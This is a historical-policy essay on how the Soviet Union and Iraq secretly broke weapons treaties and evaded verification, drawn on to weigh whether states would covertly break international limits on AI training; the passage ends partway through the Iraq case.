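# Secret Violations of Past Arms and Whaling Treaties, and What They Imply for Cheating on AI Limits

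## The argument from past cheating and the four treaties it rests on

Some governments have secretly broken treaties that limit what they may build, keep or harvest. Four cases recur in discussions of how well governments keep such treaties. The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme after joining the ban on such weapons. Iraq worked towards a nuclear bomb while inspectors visited the nuclear sites it had reported to them. The Soviet Union also built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where a missile-defence treaty prohibited it. Its whaling fleets killed far more whales than Moscow reported.

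These cases now serve as evidence in a debate about artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers want an international agreement to limit how developers train their most powerful AI systems. In its simplest form, the sceptics' reply is that states have secretly broken treaties before, so they would secretly break limits on AI.

People now use the argument from past cheating to object to proposed limits on AI. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, published a model agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under its terms, Washington and Beijing would lead a group of countries in limiting how large AI training runs could be and which kinds of AI research could go ahead. A day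 later the MIRI Technical Governance Team answered a common objection in a blog post, *Preventing covert ASI development in countries within our agreement* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people). In the post, an imagined critic says, "China always breaks its word on international agreements!" and predicts that China would sign, start a secret superintelligence project and never get caught.

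Three of the four historical cases are Soviet and one is Iraqi, so none involves China. The MIRI post does not name a real critic or list the agreements that China has allegedly broken. Using the historical cases to support the objection therefore means generalising from two twentieth-century governments to governments at large.

The critic describes covert defection, which means secretly breaking an agreement while claiming to keep it. Treaties can also fail in ways that need different remedies. A state may never join, a worry that the MIRI Technical Governance Team discusses in a separate post. Or a state may leave openly, as the United States did when it gave notice on 13 December 2001 and withdrew from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty on 13 June 2002, according to the summary *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. Secret cheating gives a government an advantage over open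 withdrawal because the other parties keep restraining themselves.

### Four questions in one

The critic's prediction runs together four questions:

- Would a state want to cheat?
- Could it hide the cheating?
- How long would the cheating stay hidden?
- What would other states do once they found out?

A government's wish to cheat depends on what it expects to gain, and often on what it thinks its rivals are doing. A government that cares about relative gains, meaning whether a rival gains more from a deal than it does, may cheat even on a treaty that leaves everyone better off. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that where checks are weak, a state has less to fear if it cheats and more reason to cheat before the other side does.

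Whether a state can hide a violation depends largely on the physical thing the treaty limits and on who has the right to look for it. Verification is how parties check whether the others are keeping an agreement. The MIRI team describes it as establishing "high confidence that some party is following the rules". Doubts about verification can prevent an agreement from being reached at all. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that the political feasibility of AI agreements can depend on whether parties can verify them.

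The discovery lag is the time between the start of a violation and when other parties have proof of it. The harm it does depends on how long the cheater needs to finish the forbidden project. A three-year lag would do limited harm if the project took ten years, and a great deal if it took two.

Proof of a violation changes little unless other states act on it. The MIRI team treats this as a separate problem, enforcement. The bodies that find violations often have no power to punish them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, can report a state to the UN Security Council, but only the Council can impose sanctions or take military action (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

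A past violation seldom bears equally on all four questions. If a government cheated on a treaty that nobody was checking, the case is good evidence about its motive but poor evidence about whether it could have fooled inspectors. People also cite these cases because the cheating happened and came to light, so the cases cannot show, whatever their details, how often parties cheat across the whole class of treaties. To know what each violation is evidence of, one has to know what the cheater had promised and who was in a position to notice.

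### What the agreements required

| Agreement | What it forbade | Who reported what to whom | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological weapons | No routine reports; parties could consult one another or complain to the UN Security Council | None |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968), with the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement | Making or acquiring nuclear weapons, for states that had none | Each such state sent the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material, then regular reports of changes | IAEA inspectors measured material at agreed points |
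| ABM Treaty (1972) | Nationwide missile defence; new early-warning radars except on the country's edge, facing outward | No routine reports; either side could raise doubts in a joint commission | Each side's own satellites and other remote sensors |
| Whaling convention (1946) | Killing protected or undersized whales; exceeding a shared Antarctic catch limit | Each government sent weekly catch figures to a bureau in Norway and reported its own infractions to the whaling commission | None; the inspectors on each ship worked for the ship's own government |

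### The Biological Weapons Convention

Negotiators in Geneva drew up the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), in *Biological Weapons Convention*. Parties commit to destroying any biological weapons they hold or diverting them to peaceful purposes. The treaty bans activities according to their purpose, so a laboratory may keep anthrax to make a vaccine but not to make a weapon. Much of the work looks the same in both cases, and it is called dual-use because it has both civilian and military uses. Suresh (2025), in *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention*, gives the example of freeze-drying, which by the 1960s had made microbes more stable and easier to use as weapons.

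A party that suspected another of a violation could ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union, like the other permanent members, held a veto. The complaining party could not ask for an inspection. Governments had considered inspections but dropped them. Non-aligned states pressed for strict verification after Britain submitted a draft convention in July 1969, but the negotiators put the demand off.

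Suresh traces the outcome to suspicion on both sides of the Cold War. Soviet officials feared that American intelligence officers would arrive disguised as inspectors. American officials worried that a hidden Soviet programme would go undetected, and resisted rules that might limit their own work on biological defence. Her short anniversary essay cites no negotiating records, so it does not establish how much each motive mattered.

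Later attempts to add checks also failed. The United States rejected a verification protocol in 2001, and Wasil and colleagues attribute an American refusal to concern about proprietary information. Parties now exchange voluntary reports, and over half took part in 2022 and 2023, which Suresh describes as a record.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its safeguards

Nuclear weapons are easier to check for than biological weapons because of the materials they require. Baker explains that obtaining weapon-usable uranium or plutonium is the hardest step in making a bomb. Both metals are rare and radioactive, which makes them unusually easy to track. Nobody could track microbes the same way, because a laboratory can grow a large stock from a tiny sample.

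The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) let states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 keep their nuclear weapons. In UNODA's text of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, Article II commits all other parties never to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Article III commits them to accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting the IAEA uses to check that states do not use nuclear material for weapons.

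The standard agreement, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), turns safeguards into a form of bookkeeping. The state first sends the IAEA a list of all the material that the agreement covers. After that it reports changes in stock within thirty days of the end of the month in which they occur. Each facility contains one or more accounting zones, and for each zone inspectors compare the books with a physical count:

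material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − counted stock

Suppose a plant starts with 100 kilograms of uranium, takes in 40, ships out 35 and then counts 104.6. By its records, it should have 105, so 0.4 kilograms is missing, and inspectors must judge whether measurement error explains it. Seals and surveillance equipment help them check that nobody moved material between counts.

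This method can catch a state that takes material out of the accounts, but not one that builds a second plant and feeds it with uranium that never entered them, because the first plant's accounts would still balance. The agreement also exempts uranium at the mine and the ore mill. The important distinction is between declared sites, which a state has reported to inspectors, and undeclared sites, which it has hidden from them.

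The agreement gives the IAEA the right and the obligation to ensure safeguards on all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities, but its inspectors' access was narrower. On routine visits they could go only to "strategic points" that the IAEA and the state had agreed on beforehand, and the state could reject individual inspectors. If the IAEA found a state's information inadequate, it could seek a special inspection elsewhere, but it first needed the state's agreement, and disputes went to the IAEA's governing board. These powers fell well short of the challenge inspections that the Chemical Weapons Convention later allowed, in which inspectors go at short notice to a place that another party suspects.

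Part of the explanation is that the inspected states would accept only limited inspections. The agreement requires the IAEA to avoid hampering a country's economic development or interfering unduly in its plants, and to demand only the minimum of information. In 1967, Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community had already opposed a clause that put safeguards on non-nuclear states alone, according to the US Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement for the Application of Safeguards in the United States*.

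The 1972 agreement was nonetheless an advance on an older type of agreement. Under the older type, according to an IAEA conference paper, states accepted safeguards only on specified facilities or materials. The IAEA later widened its aim to "credible assurance" that a state has no undeclared material or activities. It pursued this aim through the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that gave inspectors more information and wider access.

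### The ABM Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It limited interceptors that shoot down incoming nuclear missiles, so that each side would remain exposed to the other's retaliation. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (Federation of American Scientists copy) bars each side from defending its whole territory or laying the groundwork to do so. It allows each to defend its capital and one missile field, with no more than 100 interceptors at each site. A later protocol cut the two areas to one.

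In its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), the US government described large radars as key to a nationwide defence and noted that they take years to build, whereas a state could presumably add interceptors faster. Article VI of the treaty therefore confines new early-warning radars to the edge of the country, facing outward, where they can detect an attack but contribute little to defending the interior. According to the State Department's analysis of the treaty, the parties also agreed not to deploy other phased-array radars above a certain size, except to track objects in space or monitor treaties. Phased-array radars steer their beams electronically instead of turning a dish. Because of these exceptions, the legality of a large radar could depend on its purpose, which photographs cannot establish even though they can show where the radar stands and which way it faces.

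The two sides relied on photographs and did not have to admit inspectors. Article XII leaves verification to national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or deliberately hide things from them, though neither had to change its existing construction practices.

Satellites could monitor compliance because interceptor sites and large radars are easy to see and stay in place. Article V bans mobile, sea-based, air-based and space-based systems, which would have been harder to count from above. Satellites also need no permission to pass overhead. The two powers agreed to on-site inspection only later, and Baker notes that they applied it to intermediate-range missiles before they risked it on long-range ones.

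The treaty set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments could volunteer information and raise doubts that pictures could not resolve. The commission had no power to rule on disputes. By August 1988 the United States had spent more than five years pressing its complaint about the Krasnoyarsk radar, both in the commission and through other diplomatic channels.

### The whaling convention

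Fifteen governments, including the Soviet government, signed the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946), which set up the International Whaling Commission. Its rules are in an attached Schedule, which originally banned killing calves, mothers accompanying calves, and gray and right whales, though aboriginal peoples could catch gray and right whales for local use. The Schedule set minimum lengths for other species, such as 70 feet for blue whales. South of 40° South, the season for baleen whales (the toothless, filter-feeding kinds) ran from 15 December to 1 April, and factory-ship fleets could catch at most 16,000 "blue-whale units" per season. One blue whale counted as one unit, as did two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, so the fleets could have filled the limit with 32,000 fin whales.

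The catch limit covered all fleets together, and the convention barred the Commission from allotting quotas to particular ships, so the fleets raced one another for a share. A government could lawfully exempt itself from a new rule by filing an objection within ninety days.

Each government had to send its count of units to the International Bureau for Whaling Statistics in Sandefjord, Norway, within two days of the end of each week. If the total looked likely to reach 16,000 before April, the Commission, or another body it named, used those counts to set an earlier closing date and gave governments at least two weeks' notice.

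Every factory ship, a large vessel on which crews processed whale carcasses, carried at least two inspectors to keep watch around the clock. The government with jurisdiction over the ship appointed and paid them. It also prosecuted any offences and reported them to the Commission, relying on what its own inspectors had told it. The convention gave the Sandefjord bureau no independent count to check the catch reports against. A fleet that under-reported its catch could therefore keep the season open longer for everyone and distort the statistics the Commission used to judge how many whales were left.

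## The Soviet biological weapons programme: evidence from defectors and archives

The Soviet military had worked on biological weapons for more than forty years before Moscow signed the convention that banned them. Chas Bartolome (2022), in *Biopreparat*, counts 65 years of work, from 1928 to 1992, compared with 27 for the American programme. The Soviet Union broke a treaty whose final text it had negotiated with the United States, and for which it was one of the three depositaries, the governments that keep the official copies.

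### The decision to expand

By the late 1960s one faction in the Defence Ministry thought that the programme achieved little and that nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, credits its rescue to General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military side, and Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo (the Communist Party's ruling committee). Ovchinnikov wanted money for genetic engineering, a field in which Soviet science lagged badly. Until 1964 the state had suppressed orthodox genetics in favour of the theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, and in the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists still did not understand molecular biology.

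Ovchinnikov seems to have decided that only a military argument would get the money. Former weapons scientists quote him as saying that the party would never fund ten drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas acknowledges that the quotation may be apocryphal. He also describes a memorandum on using the new biology for weapons, which Ovchinnikov reportedly sent to the party's Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971. The source is Vladimir Pasechnik, an institute director who later defected. He never read the memorandum but heard what was in it from friends in the Academy of Sciences.

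The Soviet leadership approved the expansion sometime between 1969 and 1971. In 1971 Moscow also dropped its opposition to a separate treaty on biological weapons, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. When it ratified the convention in 1975, the Soviet Union declared that it possessed no biological weapons, a statement Leitenberg quotes in lecture slides for CISSM, a security-studies centre at the University of Maryland. The documents behind these decisions are still secret, so nobody outside Russia can show whether the same officials weighed the treaty and the programme together.

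Accounts date the start of the enlarged programme anywhere from 1971 to 1974, mostly because they date different events. In 1971 the leadership issued a top-secret edict ordering the creation of Biopreparat, the ostensibly civilian body that would do much of the work. Kelly (2002), in *The Trilateral Agreement*, dates its founding to 1973, and the present director of one institute that took part gives the same year for the first of three government decrees on the work. A 1974 decree promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, which gave the secret research a legitimate cover. By any of these dates, the programme was under way when the convention took effect in March 1975.

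### Biopreparat and its cover

Biopreparat was officially part of the civilian economy but reported to the 15th Directorate, which the General Staff had created to run the enlarged programme and which Smirnov headed until 1985. The Defence Ministry kept its own closed institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Biopreparat did the new genetic work and ran plants that could switch to weapons production in wartime.

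The cover worked because the Soviet Union already had a large industry that grew microbes to make drugs, dietary supplements and protein, so new laboratories and fermentation tanks did not stand out. Staff learned a cover story, or "legend", that matched their clearance. The open version was that the institute did civilian work, which was true of about 15 per cent of it. People with more access heard that the institute was developing defences against germ weapons, as the convention allows. Only those with the highest clearance were supposed to know that the work was offensive. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, 30 of 4,200 staff held that clearance, according to the CISSM slides. Many others must have guessed. Igor Domaradskij, who headed Biopreparat's research council, thought that only a child could have failed to understand what the work was for.

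This arrangement helps explain why estimates of the workforce disagree. Some published totals are 30,000–40,000, and others exceed 50,000. The lower range appears to cover Biopreparat alone, and the higher figure the whole effort, including the military, agricultural and health institutes. Nobody can check either estimate against payrolls while the archives stay closed. Both also count everyone at places such as Vector, where nearly all the staff lacked clearance for offensive work, so neither measures how many people knowingly built weapons.

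The sources agree more closely on the number of facilities. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants under civilian cover. Leitenberg lists about 45 for Biopreparat and about eight more under the Ministry of Agriculture, which worked on diseases of livestock and crops.

The largest known production capacity was at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, where an American team gained entry in 1995. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) cites an estimate that the plant could make 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days if Moscow ordered it to, but this is not an estimate of actual output. Zilinskas lists 15 disease agents that the enlarged programme turned into weapons, among them anthrax, plague, smallpox and Marburg virus. The convention banned weapons made from both genetically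 engineered and unmodified strains. Leitenberg maintains that the engineered strains were ready by 1990 but that the stockpile contained only the older, unmodified kind.

### Why Moscow broke the ban

Several of the programme's motives had little to do with foreign enemies. Scientists wanted funds, officers in the old programme wanted to keep it alive, and the armed forces wanted any technology that the Americans might acquire. Planners could also imagine military uses for the weapons. Around 1970 the General Staff judged that the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons, and Zilinskas suggests that smallpox or plague could have been used against Americans who survived a nuclear exchange. Many of the former scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed thought China was the target because of its much larger population, but none of them had clearance to see the war plans. Leitenberg wonders whether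 there was a coherent plan, since the Soviet Union built enormous production capacity but had few convincing ways to deliver the agents.

Zilinskas lists the high probability of keeping the programme secret among the six factors behind the decision. Secrecy was attractive because an enemy who did not know about a weapon could not prepare vaccines against it. The leaders gave up any deterrent value an open arsenal might have had, but they could not have had an open one after signing the convention anyway.

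Soviet officials also told their own people that the United States was cheating. All the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended briefings where the KGB, the security service, made this claim without ever presenting evidence. Some commanders may have believed the claim. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons laboratories that the government was converting to cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial.

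Washington had encouraged the suspicion. From about 1965 to mid-1971, American agencies fed Moscow false information about American biological weapons. After President Nixon renounced such weapons in November 1969, they added the claim that a secret programme continued. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake", according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their book. They also argue that a false belief about American anthrax work may have led to the massive expansion of the Soviet anthrax programme, as quoted in the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

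The evidence that this belief drove the original decision is thin. Leitenberg found no trace of the American deception in any available Politburo document or in any account of the 1971 memorandum, and no informant had heard of it. Zilinskas argues that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme had closed, even if they did not tell others. He also supposes that two published articles about genetic and ethnic weapons alarmed Smirnov, but one appeared in 1977, several years after the decision. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected, saw only cynical deception in Moscow's policy. Officials certainly used the American threat to justify the work to their staff, and later to Mikhail Gorbachev, but it is unknown whether that threat influenced the Politburo in 1971.

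### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In the spring of 1979 at least 68 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. A Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt published the first report in the West that October. American analysts then re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring, and found evidence of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19 and of a visit to the city by the defence minister. They had not recognised these signs of an accident until rumours among émigrés prompted them to look.

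Soviet officials blamed the anthrax outbreak on tainted meat. The story was plausible, since anthrax was endemic in the area and vets had reported sick animals before doctors reported sick people. American analysts concluded that the military site had leaked spores into the air. But people kept dying for nearly two months, longer than the analysts thought possible from inhaled spores, so they attributed a second wave of deaths to contaminated meat.

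The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to examine its evidence, and he was sceptical. Much of it consisted of second-hand reports from Soviet doctors, and he saw no sign of the intestinal anthrax that infected meat would have caused. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. The intelligence agencies also hurt their credibility by accusing Soviet allies of spraying a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge that investigators never substantiated. In 1989 Meselson told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet account of Sverdlovsk.

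He changed his mind after Russia let his team into the city in June 1992. Autopsy slides showed the damage typical of inhaled anthrax. Researchers had also rediscovered studies from the 1950s showing that inhaled spores can take weeks to cause illness, which explained the late deaths without contaminated meat as the cause. On a second visit, in 1993, the team mapped the victims and found that nearly all of them had been in a narrow zone running south-east from Compound 19, downwind.

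Meselson still left open what the site had been doing. He estimated that between a few milligrams and a gram had leaked, an amount small enough to have come from defensive research. William Patrick, a veteran of the American weapons programme, thought the estimate laughable, and American intelligence analysts argued that the leak must have involved pounds of anthrax, which implies a factory. Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior Biopreparat official who later defected and took the name Ken Alibek, said the compound had produced anthrax on an industrial scale. Other people from the programme said the leak happened because maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter on a vent. The medical evidence shows that the spores came from the compound, but proof that it was making weapons depends on testimony.

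### Pasechnik's defection and the Kremlin's reply

Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. Zilinskas gives the date as March, but other accounts put it in the autumn, which fits the alarm among Soviet officials in December. On 6 October an American delegation had visited Moscow's Shemyakin Institute to discuss the control of biological weapons, according to a National Academy of Sciences (1989) record. The institute's present director has named the institute among the main bodies that carried out the government's decrees, though he calls the work "biosecurity".

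Kelly writes that by the mid-1980s Britain and the United States had extensive intelligence on the Soviet programme, but that only Pasechnik's account was credible enough to make their leaders act. The discovery lag was about fourteen and a half years, counted from the convention's entry into force to his defection, or nearly sixteen if counted to the arrival of the first foreign visitors in January 1991.

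The Kremlin's response is unusually well documented because Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official, kept the papers. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) includes several of them in translation. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West that it was investigating Sverdlovsk and offering to exchange some information. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that this would contradict everything Moscow had claimed. A day later Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, withdrew the wording.

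On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors delivered a formal protest. The next day Lev Zaikov, who oversaw military industry for the Politburo, sent Gorbachev a selective history of the programme. He claimed that the Americans were doing the same, but admitted that by 1985 the Soviet military had "12 recipes and means for using them". Alibek carried the official reply to Karpov, who reportedly told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true." That August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, assured his American counterpart that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons. In his memoirs Shevardnadze alluded to an episode that might have made his counterpart doubt his honesty, and wrote that lying is "always unproductive".

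Britain and the United States kept their complaint private and pressed for access to the laboratories. According to Leitenberg, they avoided a public complaint because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev, who was making large concessions on other weapons while the Soviet Union was breaking up.

### The visits and Yeltsin's admission

A joint British and American team visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. Negotiators had spent months settling details such as the length of the visits and the vaccinations visitors needed, and the institutes used the time to clean up and prepare their stories. At Obolensk, officials invoked quarantine rules to keep the team out of the plague laboratories. At Vector, in Koltsovo, technicians admitted to smallpox research, but their superiors contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts said that sealed milling machines were for grinding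 salt. Moscow demanded visits in return, and in December a Soviet team toured four American sites, saw derelict equipment from before 1969, and claimed that the United States had a mothballed capability.

Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, temporarily ended the denials. He had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak and believed that the military and the KGB had lied to him about it. In February 1992 he told President George Bush that the American accusations were right. In April he decreed that Russia would adhere to the convention, and in May he made his admission public, saying that some of his own experts had tried to keep the truth from him. Leitenberg argues that American pressure forced the disclosure, and notes that Yeltsin promised to dismiss the officials responsible but never did.

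That September Russia, Britain and the United States issued a joint statement, known as the Trilateral Agreement, in which Russia agreed to open any non-military biological site to visitors. Alibek defected in the autumn and confirmed that the Soviet side, himself included, had deceived the visiting teams in 1991. On further visits in 1993 and 1994 the teams found large-scale production lines in hardened buildings, test chambers for airborne germs, and space for machines that filled weapons. But the agreement allowed visits to only four sites, and Russian lawyers counted neighbouring buildings as separate sites, so the visitors would have had to give up a visit elsewhere to see one.

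Russia's return visits did more lasting damage. In 1994 its inspectors asked to visit two plants of the American drug company Pfizer, which agreed only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thinks the visits probably did not expose trade secrets, but they alarmed the whole American drug industry. Meanwhile, Russia insisted on agreeing detailed rules before anyone visited its military institutes. The talks gradually stopped, and in 1996 the Americans did not answer the Russian foreign minister's last letter. No one visited the military sites under the agreement.

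### How far the evidence reaches

Defectors told the visiting teams where to go and which explanations to distrust, and the visits confirmed Pasechnik's account of every site the teams saw. But each defector knew only the compartment of the programme he had worked in. Alibek later described plans to put germ weapons on the SS-18, an intercontinental missile. He had not mentioned these plans in his debriefings, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas conclude that the Soviets never finished or tested such a weapon.

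Inspecting the buildings had the opposite weakness, because visitors could see an explosive test chamber but not what the scientists had intended to put in it. Every site they saw in Russia could also serve peaceful purposes. Kelly concedes that the visits produced no "smoking gun". He also warns that teams may interpret equipment using intelligence they already have, particularly when their hosts refuse to explain it.

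Katayev's papers prove that ministers knew of the programme and chose to hide it, something defectors and visitors could not do. The papers are less reliable on the programme itself, because officials lied to one another in them. They also leave Gorbachev's role in dispute. Hoffman finds it unclear before Zaikov's letter of May 1990, but Leitenberg, using the same collection, finds that the Politburo under Gorbachev discussed destroying the weapons stockpile as early as November 1986. Diplomats were then negotiating a ban on chemical weapons, which Soviet leaders expected to bring foreign inspectors into their plants. The leaders set a deadline of about eighteen months for destroying stocks and filling lines, but the Defence Ministry won extensions into 1990, and research continued throughout. The prospect of inspections under the chemical weapons ban pushed the leadership to start getting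 rid of biological stockpiles, which the biological convention had not achieved in over a decade.

Since Vladimir Putin came to power, Russian officials have returned to denial and now say that the Soviet Union did only defensive research. This is hard to believe given Yeltsin's admission, the Katayev papers and the defectors' accounts. The purpose of the weapons is still unclear, because the relevant archives are closed and Russia has made it a crime to reveal information about the programme.

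### The failed inspection protocol

The exposure of the programme led the convention's members to reconsider inspections. In 1992 a group of experts, under a mandate published by the United Nations, began to study whether any measures could reveal a state making or keeping biological weapons. Formal negotiations on a protocol began in 1995. *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002) reports that the United States rejected both the draft and the format of the talks in 2001, and that the rejection of the format surprised most governments. A conference to review the convention broke off that December and did not resume until November 2002, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Kelly lists the drug industry's reaction to the Russian visits among the causes of the American decision. If he is right, Russia's insistence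 on reciprocal visits helped to defeat the inspections that might have exposed its remaining secrets.

Kelly's experience also suggests limits to what the protocol could have achieved. The teams of 1993 and 1994 often gave only a day's or a weekend's notice, and the Russian government institutes were still ready for them. But surprise visits did catch private firms in the West unprepared.

### Charges and counter-charges today

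The United States has long accused Russia of keeping part of the old programme. In 2005 the State Department said that Moscow "continues to maintain an offensive" biological weapons programme, as Arms Control Today (2005) reported. It said that Russia withheld information and still employed former weapons officials in influential posts. Both are grounds for suspicion, but they are much weaker evidence than Pasechnik and Alibek supplied. In 2020 an American official spoke more cautiously of "concerns" about Russia's conduct under the convention, according to The Washington Times (2020). But in April 2025 the State Department again made a firm charge, writing in *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) that Russia was violating the convention with an offensive programme that had "continued and evolved" from the Soviet one, as The Washington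 Times (2025) reported. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who had no access to secret intelligence, were less sure. They thought that Russia might be keeping parts of the programme, but also that the situation inside the three closed military institutes might be better than outsiders feared.

In February 2026 European governments concluded that Russia had killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a toxin found in the skin of Ecuadorian frogs. The US secretary of state said he had no reason to dispute them, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. FDD treats the killing as a breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention, while Giordano (2026), in *Breaking (Bad) Biotech*, raises it in a discussion of the Biological Weapons Convention. The killing adds to the case against Moscow, but under either treaty it is weak evidence about the military programme, because the KGB ran its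 poisons work separately from Biopreparat in Soviet times and an assassin needs only a tiny quantity.

In 2022 Russia became the only state to have used the convention's complaint procedure, over a debunked story about American weapons laboratories in Ukraine. In May 2026 its ambassador in Geneva accused Germany of running a military biological programme in Ukraine. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* says the suspicion is stronger because Germany failed to submit its annual voluntary report for the first time in 40 years, but a missing report proves very little. Moscow also has a long history of inventing such charges. During the Korean War the Soviet Union, China and North Korea accused the United States of using germ weapons, and Central Committee documents from 1953 describe how the charges were faked. The convention has no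 inspectors, however, so an innocent government has no agreed way to clear itself.

### New proposals to verify the convention

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have agreed to meet for three days each year from 2023 to 2026, according to the United Nations' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). One of several proposals for checking compliance, the International Science Council's *Strengthening Compliance and Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025), recommends combining off-site monitoring with limited visits. A new body would assess compliance on a graded scale, and states could appeal against its findings. Grading might suit this field because inspectors seldom find conclusive evidence, but a government with something to hide could use appeals to delay, much as Russia used the talks over rules in the 1990s.

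In September 2025 President Donald Trump proposed to the UN General Assembly that AI systems help to oversee and enforce the Biological Weapons Convention. Annett, Giordano and Melley (2026), in *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention*, welcome the idea as a significant milestone. DiEuliis, Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, had examined its drawbacks a few months earlier. They argue that a system trained to spot suspicious biological activity could also help a violator learn to avoid suspicion, for example by designing an agent whose effects resemble a natural outbreak. A state could feed false health data into the system to hide an accident or frame a rival. Governments may refuse to take part for fear of espionage, or because they cannot see how the software reaches its conclusions.

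The Soviet case suggests another difficulty, which is that software can only analyse the data it receives. At Sverdlovsk the satellite images were already on file, and a good program might have flagged the roadblocks months before the émigré newspaper did. But the autopsy slides that established the cause stayed inside the Soviet Union for thirteen years, and Biopreparat's institutes had real civilian work to report. A monitoring system would have needed access to hospitals and laboratories, which Moscow had strong reasons to refuse.

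## Iraq's secret nuclear programme: evidence from inspections after the 1991 war

Unlike the Soviet biological programme, whose treaty provided for no inspectors, Iraq's nuclear programme had to get past them. Iraq signed the NPT in 1968, ratified it a year later and accepted safeguards, so IAEA inspectors visited the country during the 1980s, but they did not find the secret plants it was building to make material for a bomb. Other governments learned how large the programme was only after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and lost the war that followed in early 1991.

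### What the inspectors saw

Before the war, inspectors went twice a year to the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre, south of Baghdad. They checked two research reactors, a small laboratory for making fuel, and a store, which together took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) by Thorne, who later led one of the post-war teams. After an Israeli air raid in 1981, Iraq raised an earth bank more than 30 metres high around the whole centre to keep out low-flying aircraft, and the bank also blocked the view. Demetrius Perricos, who led the first post-war team, recalls that inspectors went in under heavy escort and did not know what was happening behind the banks. His account appears in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from PNNL, an American government laboratory. Another veteran in the series says that every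 part of the weapons programme began at Tuwaitha.

The accounting worked within its limits. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent U-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb, and weapon designers want about 90 per cent. Iraq's only sizeable stock near that level was reactor fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied. After the war the IAEA accounted for this fuel and eventually shipped it all out of the country, according to *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997), a history by a physicist who took part in the inspections.

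Iraq supplied the secret programme from a separate stock of nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. Some came from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and some from Iraq's own phosphate ore, extracted during fertiliser production. Iraq's declared accounts balanced because they left out both this uranium and the plants that processed it. According to *Good News From Iraq* (Goldschmidt and Dalton, 2012), the IAEA could judge whether a declaration was correct but not whether it was complete.

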